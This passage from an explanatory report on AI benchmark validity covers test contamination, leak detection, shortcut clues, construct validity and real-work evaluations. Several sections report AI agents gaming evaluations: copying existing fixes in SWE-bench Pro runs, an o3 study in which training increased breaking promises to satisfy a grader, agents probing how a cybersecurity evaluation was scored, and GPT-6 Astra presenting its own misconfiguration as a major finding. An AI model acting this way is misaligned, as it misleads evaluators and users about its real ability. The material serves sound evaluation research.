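The probe also can't show how much memory raised a model's score. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks were affected or estimate the inflation, and a model that recalls a fix after 15 turns of prompting may not recall it in an ordinary run. One ordinary run does suggest a link between memory and passing the tests. The tests for a task from Django, a web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A probe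 that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a task, since the questioner may not have found the right prompt.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, used a simpler test that gives the model no hints. They gave a benchmark question to four base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training, and let them keep writing after answering. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write the next questions in the test set, in order and with the right answers. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble". Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the stored answer all matched. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with the leaked items marked wrong.

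| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval, a set of programming problems | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the final column isn't an estimate of ability, because it counts every leaked item as one the model couldn't have solved by itself. On GSM8K, the adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The leaked problems made up 80.1% of that test, so ERNIE solved 17.2 / 19.9 ≈ 86% of the remaining ones, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the remaining problems were just as hard and new to the model, the leak added only about 5 points to its score. It probably added more, because ERNIE may also have trained on problems that it didn't write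 out.

Matches can also be misleading. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of almost identical sentences, so a model shown one can often write the other. All four models appeared to leak about 13% to 14% of it, and Qin and colleagues rightly don't count this as evidence.

Hidden tests can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked what its instructions were, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task gives none. An automatic judge found that K3.1 Pro had stated hidden rules during ordinary attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for the earlier Kimi K3. Some of these could be good guesses, since harmony textbooks list vocal ranges and a stronger model should guess better.

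### Measuring how much a leak adds

To measure how contamination affects a score, an evaluator needs to know how the model would have done without it. The classic approach is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, and 1,205 of those problems became GSM1k.

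A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K could reflect harder problems, so Zhang and colleagues checked for this in several ways. When they showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models that predate GSM8K, and so couldn't have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

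The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have bigger gaps, which suggests memorisation. But the best models of the time showed almost no gap, and Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. So contamination had inflated some models' scores but didn't fully explain them.

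Strong models may have seen GSM8K even though their gaps are small, because a model that can solve 96% of new problems can gain at most 4 points from memorising the old ones. Zhang and colleagues thought that strong models had probably learned to do the arithmetic whether or not the test had leaked. Their evidence was that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no gap, and the company was unlikely to have kept the test out of that model alone.

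In more recent studies, researchers contaminate models on purpose so that they know exactly what leaked. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one of which was fine-tuned with three copies of six benchmarks added to its data. The paper reports that this raised its scores on those benchmarks by 10.8 points on average. The score rose from 21.67% to 40% on one mathematics competition but stayed at 77.5% on another.

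Fine-tuning on test questions may also teach a real skill, which a simple before-and-after comparison would count as cheating. *CoEval* (2026) separates the two. Its researchers made a very small model memorise 200 public science questions and then tested it on 100 fresh ones:

| | Memorised questions | Fresh questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before fine-tuning | 62.5% | 53% | about 10 points |
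| Small model after fine-tuning | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |

The small model gained 37.5 points on the public questions and 21 on questions it had never seen, so only about 16 points came from memorising the questions. Those points were enough to put it ahead of GPT-4o mini on the public set, though it was behind on the unseen one.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removed real skill from the comparison by using 2,048 four-choice programming tasks in which the right answer depended on an arbitrary secret that nobody could work out from the task. For each model and type of task, Singh fine-tuned one version on the secrets for half the tasks and another on the secrets for the other half, so every task had one version that had seen its secret and one that hadn't. The models scored about 25% on tasks whose secrets they hadn't seen, the rate expected from guessing,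 and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose secrets they had seen, depending on the model and type of task.

These figures can't be used to correct scores on leaked benchmarks in general, because the tasks were artificial and each secret appeared in training many times. But a company that controls its own training could use the same design on its long-division slice. It would put half the test questions into one model's training data and the other half into a second model's, then measure how much scores on each half rose.

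### Why rewording the questions can miss a leak

Many evaluators check for contamination by rewording the questions and seeing whether the score drops. This works if the model has memorised the exact text, but it may have learned something that still helps after the rewording. In Singh's experiment, nearly all the gain remained when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained even when Singh also changed the structure of the data or code around them.

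Opoku and Banahene found the same thing with real questions. After they fine-tuned four models on GSM8K problems, scores rose 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. A check that compares the original with a paraphrase would detect only the 6-point difference and miss about 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. They applied such a check to five public models and found no sign of contamination, but they caution that this rules out much less than it seems to.

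Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found the opposite. They trained small models from scratch on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, but fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The results probably differ because of model size. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters and could hardly solve any competition problems, so it could only reproduce memorised answers. A bigger model can recognise a reworded problem and connect it to the answer it memorised. If this explanation is right, rewording will catch fewer leaks as models improve.

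Changing the task itself is a tougher check. MaxxBench altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updated the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues reran the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Testing a model that had never seen the originals on both versions would show how much, as testing the two old models did for GSM1k.

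### Private sets, date splits and marker strings

Keeping test items out of training is better than estimating the damage later, and the most direct way to do it is to keep them private. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, publishes a leaderboard and a few examples but not its test set. This makes its results harder for outsiders to reproduce. The questions also aren't completely private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that companies wouldn't train on GSM1k, but held back a few extra problems in case they did. Even if the test set stays private, a developer can still train on thousands of similar questions, which may raise the score by more than it raises ability elsewhere.

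A date split compares items from before and after a model's training data ends. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) does this with an Indian engineering entrance exam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored 4.3 to 5.3 points lower on the 2025 exam than on those from 2019 to 2024. Open models scored about the same on both, which suggests that the 2025 exam wasn't simply harder. The drop could be mild contamination, but it is within the margin of error, which is about 5.7 points for a score near 80% on the 190 new questions.

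*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date doesn't by itself show that a test set is clean. A new exam may reuse an old question, and a bug report from this month may describe a fault that people discussed online last year. The billing team is in a better position than most because its code is private. It can use bugs that staff reported after the model's training ended, and check that nobody had posted the code publicly.

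A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's author puts in every file. Developers can then filter out of their training data any document that contains it, and OpenAI recommends that they filter strictly. This doesn't work if a developer ignores the string, or if somebody copies the questions to another site without it.

Markers can also provide evidence after a leak. Suppose an author includes ten meaningless questions with four options each and picks the "correct" answers at random. A model that hasn't seen the file should match two or three of them. The chance of matching all ten by luck is about one in a million (1 in 4¹⁰). Opoku and Banahene note that randomised markers can give stronger evidence than their own method, but the author has to add them before publishing the benchmark.

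One recommended test for benchmarks that are already public uses the order of the items. That order is arbitrary, so a model that assigns a much higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones has probably trained on the file. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It also doesn't show how many points the model gained by training on the benchmark.

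### Clues in the items

A model can also do well on questions it has never seen if they contain clues to the answer. Suppose the engineer turns the arithmetic test into multiple choice and makes every wrong answer a round number. A model could then pick the only option that isn't round. To find such clues, an evaluator can use a partial-input baseline, in which a model gets only part of each item, too little to solve it properly. Here it would get the four options without the question. If it scores much higher than the 25% expected from guessing, the options contain clues.

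This check became well known through research on language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple program could often give the right answer from the second sentence alone. The crowdworkers who wrote contradictions had tended to use words like "nobody" and "never", so the program could use those words to identify contradictions.

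In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen looked for a different shortcut, one that uses both sentences and so can't be detected by a partial-input baseline. They suspected that models predicted "implies" whenever the sentences shared most of their words. So they wrote pairs where that rule fails, such as "The lawyer was paid by the judge" and "The lawyer paid the judge". Models that did well on the standard test did very badly on many of these.

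The same problem now affects tests of whether models can interpret images. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues ran four leading models on six benchmarks without showing them the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy, and they often described images they had not been given. The researchers also removed the images from a large set of chest X-ray questions and trained a small text-only model on the remaining text. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models and on average scored more than 10% higher than radiologists.

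The 70% to 80% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it ignores guessing. If a model gets 75% of yes-or-no questions right with the images and 55% without them, it keeps 73% of its accuracy, although 55% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The text-only model is stronger evidence that a model can score well without the images, since it learned to exploit patterns in the questions and did better than models that were given the X-rays.

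Asadi and colleagues also tried removing every question that any of three models could answer without the image. This cut MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, from 1,042 questions to 240, and changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks they cleaned. But the questions have five options, so if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of them. Many of the removed questions may therefore have been sound. The remaining questions are those that all three models got wrong without the image, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on them with the images, less than the 20% expected from guessing. An evaluator could reduce this problem by running each model several times without the image and removing only the questions that it answers correctly almost every time.

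The wording of the prompt also affects the score. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they just left the image out. The baseline should therefore use the benchmark's normal instructions, or it may miss some of the clues that let a model answer without the image.

Some benchmarks pass this check. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, models without the images score about 25% on the multiple-choice questions, which is what guessing would give. This rules out clues in the text but not in the images. Researchers found that a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray, and a question-only baseline would not reveal that.

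A more direct check is to change the part of the input that should matter and see whether the answer changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical model that saw only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two models that had the images. Answering "no" every time would score 52%, so this is better evidence that those two models did poorly than that the questions contain clues. On 452 of the questions, the finding was always present, so the text-only model reached 91.8%, and answering "yes" every time would score 100%.

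The researchers then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the right answer was the opposite. One image model, LLaVA-Med-7B, changed none of its correct answers, because it answered "yes" to every question. The four systems that did use the images changed about half of their correct answers. They also changed 18% to 26% of them when the new X-ray had the same right answer as the original, so some of the changes were unrelated to the finding. Without this second swap, the researchers would have overestimated how well the systems read the X-rays.

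### Satisfying the grader

The billing team's grader runs tests on a patch, but these don't detect how the model produced it. SWE-bench Pro's tests had the same limitation, so models that copied fixes from the projects' histories passed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also saw agents finding existing fixes and changed its own copy of the benchmark to prevent it, but warned that more capable models might find other ways. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve flagged more than 12% of the runs it reviewed for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as cheating. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so it has an interest in finding problems with SWE-bench Pro.

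A copied fix is correct and should pass, so better tests wouldn't have helped. To find the copying, someone has to read the record of what the agent did. If 12% of a model's runs contain copied fixes and they all pass, copying accounts for at most 12 points of its score, and for less if the model could have solved some of those tasks anyway. An evaluator can find out how much less by removing the model's access to the fixes and rerunning the same tasks.

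The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding agent index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so the whole change cannot be attributed to copying.

Weak tests give a model another way to pass. A model is more likely to exploit them if training has taught it to do whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. The researchers took versions from different points in its reinforcement learning, all without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other on invented documents describing a grader that rewards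 honesty. Both sets of documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The researchers then gave the copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The earlier version's behaviour changed by 16 points depending on what the model had learned about the grader, and the late version's changed by 78. The trend was also upward on average across 14 coding evaluations, though it varied among them. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, but they show that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to side with its grader. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation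 had tried to learn how it was scored.

An ordinary benchmark can't detect this tendency where its grader is right, because doing the task and passing the grader's check then require the same response. An evaluator should therefore judge a sample of passing responses in a way the model couldn't have prepared for, such as by running new tests or having an engineer review them. Suppose one model passes the billing team's tests on 70 bugs and engineers accept 63 of the patches, while a newer model passes on 80 and engineers accept 62. The newer model is better at passing the tests but has fixed one fewer bug, so the team can't assume that a grader that was good enough for last year's model is good enough for this one.

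### Random error and shortcuts

Adding questions to a test reduces the random error in a score, but it doesn't correct for shortcuts, which change what the score measures. Suppose model A can solve 80% of a certain kind of problem and model B can solve 60%, but B has memorised the answers to half of the test. A will score about 80%, and so will B (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60%). With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the tie could be luck. With 10,000 questions, the margin is under 1 point, and if half of those have leaked as well, the tie looks like solid evidence that the models are equally good. B's score partly measures what B trained on, and the only way to recover the 60% is to find out which questions leaked.

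## Comparing benchmark scores with other evidence of ability

Outsiders often can't find out which questions leaked, but they can compare a model's score with other evidence about the model. This may include its scores on other tests meant to measure the same ability, or people's experience using it for the work that the test is meant to predict.

### Two reasoning tests and a knowledge test

Suppose a company runs 40 models on two tests of "reasoning" and one of general knowledge, then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests across the models.

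| | Reasoning test A | Reasoning test B | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test A | 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning test B | 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Knowledge test | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 |

If tests A and B measured the same ability, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other (convergent evidence) than with scores on the knowledge test (discriminant evidence). But A's correlation is 0.55 with B and 0.80 with the knowledge test, which means it shares about 30% of its variation with B and 64% with the knowledge test. These results don't support calling both A and B measures of reasoning.

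The table doesn't show why. Test A may mostly measure knowledge of facts, or the tests may cover two different skills that are both called reasoning, such as logic puzzles and planning. Test B may also be too short. Random error in a test lowers its correlation with everything else, and the usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If B's reliability is 0.5 and the other two tests' is 0.9, the corrected correlation between A and B is 0.55 / √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82, and between A and the knowledge test it is 0.80 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89. Most of the difference disappears, so the company should check B's reliability before it concludes anything about the label.

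Two tests can correlate strongly across models of very different sizes even if they measure unrelated abilities, because larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among primary-school pupils because older children have bigger feet and read better.

Suppose test A and the knowledge test both correlate 0.8 with model size, and test B correlates 0.6 with it. Size alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between A and the knowledge test, and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between A and B. A partial correlation estimates what remains after removing the effect of size z:

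r(xy without z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

This gives 0.16 / 0.36 ≈ 0.44 for A and the knowledge test, and 0.07 / 0.48 ≈ 0.15 for A and B. The two reasoning tests, A and B, have very little in common except that big models score higher on both.

If models reason better because they are larger, controlling for size also removes some of the variation in the ability that the company wants to measure. It is safest to look at the correlations both with and without that control.

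### The study of 56 benchmarks

Researchers from Michigan, Stanford, Microsoft and elsewhere made this kind of comparison on a much larger scale in the September 2026 study *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

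Benchmark authors describe what they measure in inconsistent terms, so the researchers first had to group the benchmarks. They took a short phrase about the benchmark's purpose from each original paper and gave similar phrases the same label. For example, they labelled both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as safety detection. They used existing categories from HELM, an older collection of benchmarks, where it had them. The final set had four labels for capabilities (knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation) and seven for safety (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour). Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests.

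Each model answered up to 1,000 items per benchmark. The researchers then dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one. They dropped four more because their model rankings hardly matched HELM's, probably due to differences in answer format. The comparison with HELM was rough, since only three models appeared in both datasets. The main analysis covers the remaining 48 benchmarks.

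Among the capability benchmarks, models that ranked high on one knowledge benchmark usually ranked high on the others, and the same was true of reasoning. But in three of the safety groups (refusal, safety detection and bias), correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative, so a good score on one bias benchmark is weak evidence of how a model would do on another.

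However, the capability groups failed the discriminant check. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Only summarisation was distinct from the other groups. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

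The researchers checked these patterns using the models' responses to individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the results and tried to predict them in two ways, first by assuming each model had a single ability for both benchmarks and then by assuming it had a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response receives a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions.

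| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Any two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Any two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating two tests as measures of separate abilities helped less when one was labeled a knowledge test and the other a reasoning test than when both were labeled reasoning tests, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels.

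The figure for refusal and over-refusal is harder to interpret. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they did well on refusal benchmarks and badly on over-refusal benchmarks. A single tendency to refuse could explain this pattern by raising one score and lowering the other, but a single ability that raises both scores could not. Either way, the benchmarks are useful together, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect refusal score.

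### When the format matters more than the label

Tests can also agree because they have similar formats. In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and checking whether scores follow the trait or the method. The 56-benchmark study tried this with gender and racial bias. If the benchmarks measure gender bias, a model's gender-bias score on one should agree with its gender-bias score on another. Instead, gender-bias scores agreed more closely with racial-bias scores from the same benchmark.

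The researchers then compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label (0.275 against 0.138 in a regression). When they classified formats only by whether a model did the grading, the effect of the label disappeared. Format and label are difficult to separate because refusal benchmarks often use model graders. But the multiple-choice version of one refusal benchmark, SGBench, grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with model-graded refusal benchmarks. A company that wants convergent evidence should therefore look for a second test with a different format, since two tests may agree just because they use the same kind of grader.

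This method can reveal mislabeled benchmarks. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, asks questions like who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reads carelessly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model. By contrast, OR-Bench fitted its over-refusal label much better than any capability label, by 0.52 to 0.62.

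The researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for general ability in these comparisons. This weakens the finding that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks are indistinguishable, because two quite different abilities would produce the same pattern if both rose with model size. The disagreement among safety benchmarks is more convincing, since a shared dependence on general ability should have made their rankings more similar. It still doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad, because "bias" may cover several traits that don't vary together, in which case each needs its own label.

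### Adding model size to the statistics

Ryan Kearns tried to address general ability directly in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis from February 2026. Kearns used results for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. Model size therefore explains some of the agreement between the tasks, but much of it remains unexplained.

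Social scientists usually analyse such data with a latent factor model, which explains many scores by a few unobserved abilities. In matrix form it is

B = LF + E,

where B holds the scores, F holds each model's abilities, L shows how much each task depends on each ability, and E is error specific to a task. Computer scientists have tended to use principal component analysis instead, which compresses the scores without setting aside any error of that kind. A quirk of one benchmark's format can then end up in the estimate of ability.

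Kearns's "structured capabilities model" keeps the error term but lets abilities depend on size:

B′ = L(w log n + ε) + E.

Here n is the number of parameters, w measures how strongly each ability grows with size, and ε is the part of an ability that size doesn't explain. B′ contains the scores, transformed to account for guessing and for levelling off near 100%.

The ordinary factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation and rose with model size. In Kearns's model, this split into three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Roughly, the first covered simple counting and parsing, the second covered tasks such as logical deduction and sarcasm, and the third, which appeared mainly in the largest models, covered multi-step problems.

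Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size, and that including size in the model revealed this. But Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores and no information about size, and its three main factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor. Adding size did improve two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, although the models without it fitted slightly better in absolute terms.

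To test the method, Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then estimated how those abilities related to scores on the hidden task, using the 80% of models that did worst on it, and used that relationship to predict the scores of the best 20%. This test is demanding, and it resembles a company's attempt to predict how a new, stronger model will perform.

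| Method | Average squared error on the best 20% of models |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.561 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |

Kearns's model had a smaller error than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its advantage could easily be luck (p = 0.637). That p-value comes from a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, even though both methods predicted the same tasks. Comparing the published errors task by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One task, about working out when somebody could have gone somewhere, accounts for about 70% of the difference between the average errors.

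The thesis shows that a model's scores on several benchmarks predict its score on a new one much better than its size does. It also offers a promising way to include size in the analysis, but doesn't yet show that this method is better. The method needs parameter counts, which companies rarely publish for their leading models, and every task in the data was multiple choice.

### Two models with the same index score

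The company cares more about whether scores predict useful work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch has also tested models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning research and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how reviewers judge the output against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The score is the percentage the output meets, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

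In the first round in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. Its report met many of the requirements, but a person who trusted it would have been worse off than with no report.

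Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. The two in the title were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

A 17-point difference in requirements met could mean a proportionally larger difference in tasks completed. If a task has ten requirements and a model's chance of meeting each is independent, a model that meets 82% of requirements will complete the whole task about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰), and one that meets 65% will complete it about 1% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, which may be why even Fable 5.2 completed no tasks.

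An index can hide differences between models because it combines results from different kinds of tasks. For the previous pair of models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but on software benchmarks alone Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. That pair then tied on Epoch's tasks, so in both rounds the OpenAI model did worse against its rival at real work than the index suggested. Two comparisons at a single organisation are weak evidence of a general pattern, but they show that models with equal index scores aren't always equally useful.

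Another test of professional work ranks the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) use 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. Both results may be right, because Epoch's tasks lean towards research and judgement. "Real work" is nearly as broad a label as "reasoning", so the billing team would learn more from the software results than from either overall ranking.

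Scores on real work can also change quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents paid freelance projects and counts how often evaluators find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. A comparison between benchmark scores and real work can go out of date within months, so evaluators have to repeat it for new models.

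### Models that know the answer and people who don't get it

On Epoch's tasks the model produces the finished work, but in many products a person has to ask the right question and act on the reply. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, tested this kind of use with other colleagues at Oxford in a randomised trial, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked 1,298 members of the British public to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and say what kind of care to seek. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

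| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. The transcripts suggest this was because users often left out important symptoms and, even when a model mentioned the right condition, didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions.

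The researchers also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted this result. Scores on medical exam questions didn't, and neither did conversations in which another language model played the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real people, the same problem Caban described in tests of customer-service agents.

Because all three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice, the trial doesn't establish how much today's models would help. But it does show that a model's score alone can be a very poor estimate of how a person will do with it, so a company with a medical chatbot needs results from people using it.

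### Code that passes the tests and still gets rejected

METR's study of SWE-bench Verified compares the benchmark's automatic grader with the judgment of software maintainers. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 contributions from AI agents that dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. On average, the share the maintainers would accept was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

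Maintainers are inconsistent too, and might reject a patch that their project once accepted. METR therefore also had them review the original human patches as a baseline. If they accepted 70% of those human patches and 35% of the agents' passing patches, the agents' adjusted rate would be 35 / 70 = 50%, because maintainers would accept even a patch of human quality only 70% of the time. After this kind of adjustment, METR still found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed.

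Their reasons affect what the billing team should do next. Some patches failed to fix the main problem or broke other code, so the tests had given the wrong result and someone could write better ones. Others worked but were badly written, which no extra test of behaviour would catch.

METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents in the study had only one attempt. It also found weaker evidence that the agents were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's.

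### The argument that rankings are enough

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning," according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that researchers have mostly used benchmarks to choose between methods, and that for this purpose the order of the scores matters more than their size. For example, a benchmark that understates every method's score by 20% still ranks the methods in the right order.

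The main evidence comes from researchers who rebuilt well-known test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They expected that, after a decade of tuning models to the same test images, the gains might not carry over to new ones. Accuracy fell on both, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10, whereas the gains should have shrunk if the newer models had only adapted to the old images.

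Much of the ImageNet drop may have come from how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues matched old and new images by how often crowdworkers agreed with the label, which they estimated from a few workers per image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in those estimates had let harder images into the new set. Correcting for this reduced a drop of 11.7 points to about 3.6 but did not change the finding about the order of the models.

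Other replications also found stable rankings. Yadav and Bottou recovered 50,000 lost test images for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, and found that error rates had been slightly off but the order of the methods was broadly reliable. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different, with other categories and noisy labels from the web. When they trained well-known model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. Rankings also stayed stable when Epoch AI corrected the errors in FrontierMath.

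This is strong evidence, and critics of benchmarks tend to give it too little weight. But in the image studies, every model had trained on the same images. Language-model developers choose their own training data, and some of them use data that resembles the test much more than others do. When this raises some models' scores more than others', the ranking no longer reliably shows which model is better. In an extreme case, ERNIE fell from first place to last once Qin and colleagues marked its leaked items wrong. As a remedy, Hardt, Guanhua Zhang and Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo have proposed giving every model the same practice material for a benchmark before testing it. They found that rankings on different benchmarks then agree much better. However, the results show how good the models become after practice, and most customers will use them as sold.

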